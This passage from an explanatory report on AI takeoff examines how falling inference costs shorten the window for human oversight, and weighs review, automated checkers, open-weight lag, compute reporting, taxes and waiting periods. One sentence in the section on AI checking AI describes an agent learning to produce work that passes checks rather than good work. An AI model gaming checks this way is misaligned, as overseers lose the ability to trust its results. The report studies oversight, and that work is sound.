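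Other forecasts mostly fall in between. In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters. In a simple model by Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, AI does 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

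The evidence for faster AI research is stronger than the evidence for an explosion. METR found that the pace roughly doubled at one company, on tasks with clear answers, and by the best available calculation the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The AI Futures Project's dates require the feedback to strengthen considerably within a year. This is possible, since it has been strengthening, but one company's heavily redacted data is a narrow basis for such a confident forecast.

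A later date would not necessarily bring a gentler takeoff. If compute only doubled each year until 2040, Erdil's median date, there would be about 8,000 times as much as at the end of 2026. An AI that learned every kind of work at once that year could start with an enormous number of copies. If AI instead learned one kind of work after another before then, most of those chips would already be running earlier AI workers.

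## How much time falling costs leave for human oversight

The oversight window is the time in which people can still check AI labour and set rules for it. This window is shorter when a takeoff begins with 20 million cheap copies than when it begins with 20,000 expensive ones.

### When the window opens and closes

The window for human oversight opens when an AI can do useful work at a price somebody will pay, even if a person would do the same work for much less. Before then, regulators and safety researchers can only guess how such an AI will go wrong. The window can close when there is too much work to check, when people can no longer tell good results from bad ones, when firms have dismissed the staff who could take over from a faulty AI, or when anyone can run the AI where the rules can't be enforced.

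The first of these is the easiest to put into numbers. If N₀ copies start work when the ability arrives, their number grows g-fold each year, and people can check at most N* copies, the window lasts

ln(N* / N₀) / ln g years

Suppose people can check at most two million AI copies, and the number running grows tenfold a year. If each copy needs so many chips that only 20,000 can run at first, people can check them all for two years. If 20 million can run from the start, there are already too many to check. In the first case, doubling the number of reviewers adds only 3.6 months, because the number of copies doubles in that time.

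### While AI labour is still expensive

When inference is expensive, developers can run fewer copies of a new model at first. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that governments should therefore care whether developers improve AI through larger training runs or through more inference. If a developer reaches a new ability by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and so take on 1% as many tasks, on the model's first day.

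Each task could also cost up to 100 times as much. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version, suggests that the first human-level AIs might therefore cost more than people. Officials could watch demonstrations and safety researchers could study the systems before most employers had reason to buy them. Only a few companies could afford to run many copies, and a regulator could monitor those companies. Monitoring data centres would be harder, because developers can spread inference over many smaller ones, whereas a training run needs a single enormous one.

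Li and Bye's estimate supports Ord on the number of copies, since the same chips could run far more agents with a cheap model than with the best models. The prediction that early human-level AI would cost more than people has less support, because frontier agents in METR's tests cost only about 3% as much as people.

A period when AI workers cost more than humans would also be short. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that hard new tasks cost a lot in inference, but noted that the cost of any fixed ability falls fast. At the rates Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, even an AI that starts at 100 times the human price would fall to that price in about 16 months. That delay would be useful for testing a model, but few legislatures could write and pass a law in that time.

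High AI bills do not slow deployment much either. IMD, a business school, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent costing $500 to $2,000 a month each. Even $2,000 a month is only a tenth of the cost of an engineer paid $120 an hour, so the agent could still have been good value despite Uber's poor budgeting.

Business use is already moving away from the most expensive models. Using data from the spending platform Ramp, Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. Frontier models' share of their use fell from 53% in early August to 45%. A regulator who watched only frontier models would now miss more than half of this use, although many of the cheaper models come from the same few companies.

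A company might also make an expensive ability cheap before outsiders see it. Ord describes a repeated cycle of boosting a model with extra inference, then training a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way by playing against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't, which is still professional standard.

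Ord knew of no company that had done the same with language models by October 2025. If one did, the new ability would be expensive only while the company kept it internal, and everyone else would first encounter it when it was already cheap. Ord therefore saw great value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do.

### When checking costs more than the AI

Once inference is cheap, most of the cost of AI work is human review. In the $60 office, the 13-fold fall in compute prices raises review's share of the cost of an accepted task from 83% to more than 98%. Making compute free would then save only another 30 cents per accepted task, while shortening each review from ten minutes to nine would save $2.

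The shorter check would have saved the same $2 before the price fall, so cheap compute doesn't make careless checking more profitable on any single task. But it makes AI worth using for far more tasks. It also leaves competing firms with few costs to cut besides checking, so a firm that checks less than its rivals can charge less.

Better agents also give an office less reason to check their work. If each check costs $10 and one in a hundred results is bad, the office spends $1,000 for every error it catches, compared with $20 if half are bad. Suppose each error is a wrongly refused claim that costs the claimant $3,000 but costs the office only $500 in complaints and corrections. The office then saves money by not checking, but claimants lose three times what it saves on checks.

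Making a firm pay for the whole loss from an AI error would give it a reason to keep checking the AI's work. But liability works only if someone can trace the loss to the firm and the firm can afford to pay, so it is poor protection against errors that do more damage than the firm is worth.

### How many reviewers it would take

Li and Bye's agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If each hour of that work needs ten minutes of review, 23 to 117 million full-time reviewers would be needed. The upper figure is more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States.

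This assumes that all AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 run top models around the clock, that an agent does an hour of human work in an hour, and that a check takes ten minutes whatever the job. The next table changes the first two assumptions.

| Use of the chips | Equal to this many employees | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All run top models | 140–700 million | 23–117 million |
| A fifth run top models | 28–140 million | 5–23 million |
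| All run top models, at six times human speed | 840 million–4.2 billion | 140–700 million |
| All run a cheap model | 8 billion | 1.3 billion |

The number of reviewers is always a sixth of the number of employees. If AI only replaced people who could review its work, there would be plenty of reviewers, since six people would lose their jobs for every reviewer needed. The shortage comes from work that nobody used to do, such as the thousands of extra experiments an AI company can run once agents are cheap. Reviewers also have to know the job, and it is unclear where future reviewers would learn it if agents did all the junior work.

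Few firms would check everything. If they checked one result in a hundred, chosen at random, the case in the first row would need only 230,000 to 1.2 million reviewers. A random sample measures ordinary error rates well. If an agent gets 1% of claims wrong, every thousand claims the office checks will include about ten mistakes. But sampling offers little protection against rare disasters. If an agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a 1% sample has one chance in a hundred of including it, and the damage may be done before anyone looks.

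### Letting AI check AI

Cheaper inference also makes automated checking cheaper. If a second agent uses as much compute to check a result as the first used to produce it, the check costs $2 at the old price and about 15 cents at the new one, compared with $10 for a person. Checking takes no longer when there are more agents to check, because the checkers can be copied too. Checking a result is also often easier than producing it. Finding a proof or repairing a program may take days, but a computer can verify the proof or run the program's tests in minutes.

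An automated checker can be useful without replacing people completely. Suppose ten results in a thousand are bad, and the checker catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. People then review 59 results instead of 1,000. That reduces the 23 to 117 million reviewers needed to between one and seven million, but one bad result in ten gets through.

A second checker helps only if it catches bad results that the first one misses. If each misses a tenth of them, and their errors are independent, together they miss only a hundredth. But if both are copies of the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may miss the same ones, and then the second check adds nothing. The checker may also share the worker's mistaken standard for a good result. Worse, an agent that has learned to produce work that passes checks, instead of work that is good, will look better the more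 a firm relies on checks.

People therefore still have to test the automated checker, for example by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. This takes far fewer people than reading every result. It works where people can recognise an error when they see one, as in insurance claims and most code, but works badly for research plans and long-term decisions, where nobody can say for certain which results were bad. Automated checking probably keeps oversight of routine work possible for much longer than human review could, but it is least reliable for the work that would drive a takeoff.

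### How long an ability stays with its developer

A company that runs its own model can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these controls if it releases the weights, because people can then download them, remove the safeguards and run as many copies of the model as their chips allow. A rule that binds only the leading developers therefore works for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with theirs.

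Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. Several major open models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag using the length of task that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used tests of hacking and computer security.

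| What the estimate compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |

Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days on 3 December. Developers may have had equally good private models for some time, in which case outsiders have less warning than the lag suggests and the developers have more.

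Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. They seem unlikely to keep improving faster than closed models, since recent estimates for the best closed models give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Open models' longer lag in cybersecurity is more reassuring, because cybersecurity is one of the abilities governments most want to control.

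Running millions of copies still takes millions of chips, so open weights alone don't give everyone a huge AI workforce. Ord expected costly inference to make open-weight models less important for this reason, but made an exception for people who need only a few tasks done well. A test that Stewart and colleagues describe supports the exception. In a controlled setting, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 reverse-engineered security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. The attacks cost about $1,000 each, which is too little to deter attackers.

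### Reporting compute

Governments could try to gain more time for oversight by identifying sooner which AI systems need attention. Existing rules mostly rely on the compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law uses a threshold of 10^26 and a revenue test.

Heavy use of inference undermines these limits. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, an answer with that much extra inference would cost $100. That could be worth it to someone planning a cyberattack, even though it is far too much to spend on a routine insurance claim.

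Extra inference often stops helping well before that point, and the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, so Ord did not want to abandon the limits. One fix would be to set a lower limit for models trained to use a lot of inference. Another would be to test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The European code of practice for these models already requires developers to take inference into account.

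Reports of how many chips run agents would address the number of copies more directly. A government could combine them with the number of agents per chip to work out how much AI labour was in use and how fast it was growing. According to Stewart and colleagues, about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in China and most of the rest is in the United States, so reports from those two countries would cover most of it. A government might learn from the reports a year ahead that there would soon be more work than people could check, though reporting would not by itself delay that point.

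### Taxing AI use

A tax on inference would make AI labour more expensive and so delay the date at which it becomes cheaper than people. If the tax adds a fraction τ (tau) to a price that falls f-fold each year, the delay is

ln(1 + τ) / ln f years

A tax that doubled the price of inference would add about three months for human oversight if prices fell 13-fold a year, or about five months if they fell 4.7-fold a year, the rate for older abilities. To add a year at the faster rate, the tax would have to raise the price 13-fold.

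The tax would also delay the use of AI mainly in low-paid work, with little effect on AI research, where oversight matters more. In the $60 office, it would raise the cost of an accepted task from $24 to $28, and the office would go on using AI. In the $6 office, it would raise the cost from $6 to $10, so the office would keep its staff until compute got cheaper. The tax would make automated checking more expensive too, and customers could avoid the tax by buying from another country.

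A legal minimum for human review would hold up better as prices fall. If the $60 office had to spend 20 minutes on each check, an accepted task would cost $44 with the AI, and at least $40 even if compute were free. AI work could then grow only as fast as firms found reviewers. The expense of review would also give firms a strong reason to evade the rule, for example by having someone approve results without reading them. The rule makes most sense for decisions that can do serious harm, where a regulator can inspect the reviews as well as count them.

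### Waiting periods and voluntary delays

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much better model before using it to develop the next one.

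Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for rules.

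The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can use much of what it learns in the later training run.

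Waiting periods cause more delay because they apply to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
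|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are similar partly because they are based on the same forecasting model, which predicts a very fast takeoff. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

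If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to protect its weights from theft, it keeps control of the model for longer, which matters more than delaying arrival by two or three days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company gave anything up, though evaluators inside it could. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that a fake pause would sacrifice the company's reputation for very little gain.

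Critics think the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports waiting periods but would prefer limits on companies' use of compute for AI research, and wants companies to pause such research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

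Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, more time than any American company or government could gain alone. Waiting periods and voluntary delays would provide a useful part of the time needed if one or two years are enough, but very little of it if Lifland is right.

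Competition limits how long one company can delay in either case. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Raschka's measure, the lead over the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days, so another six-week delay would use up almost half of it.
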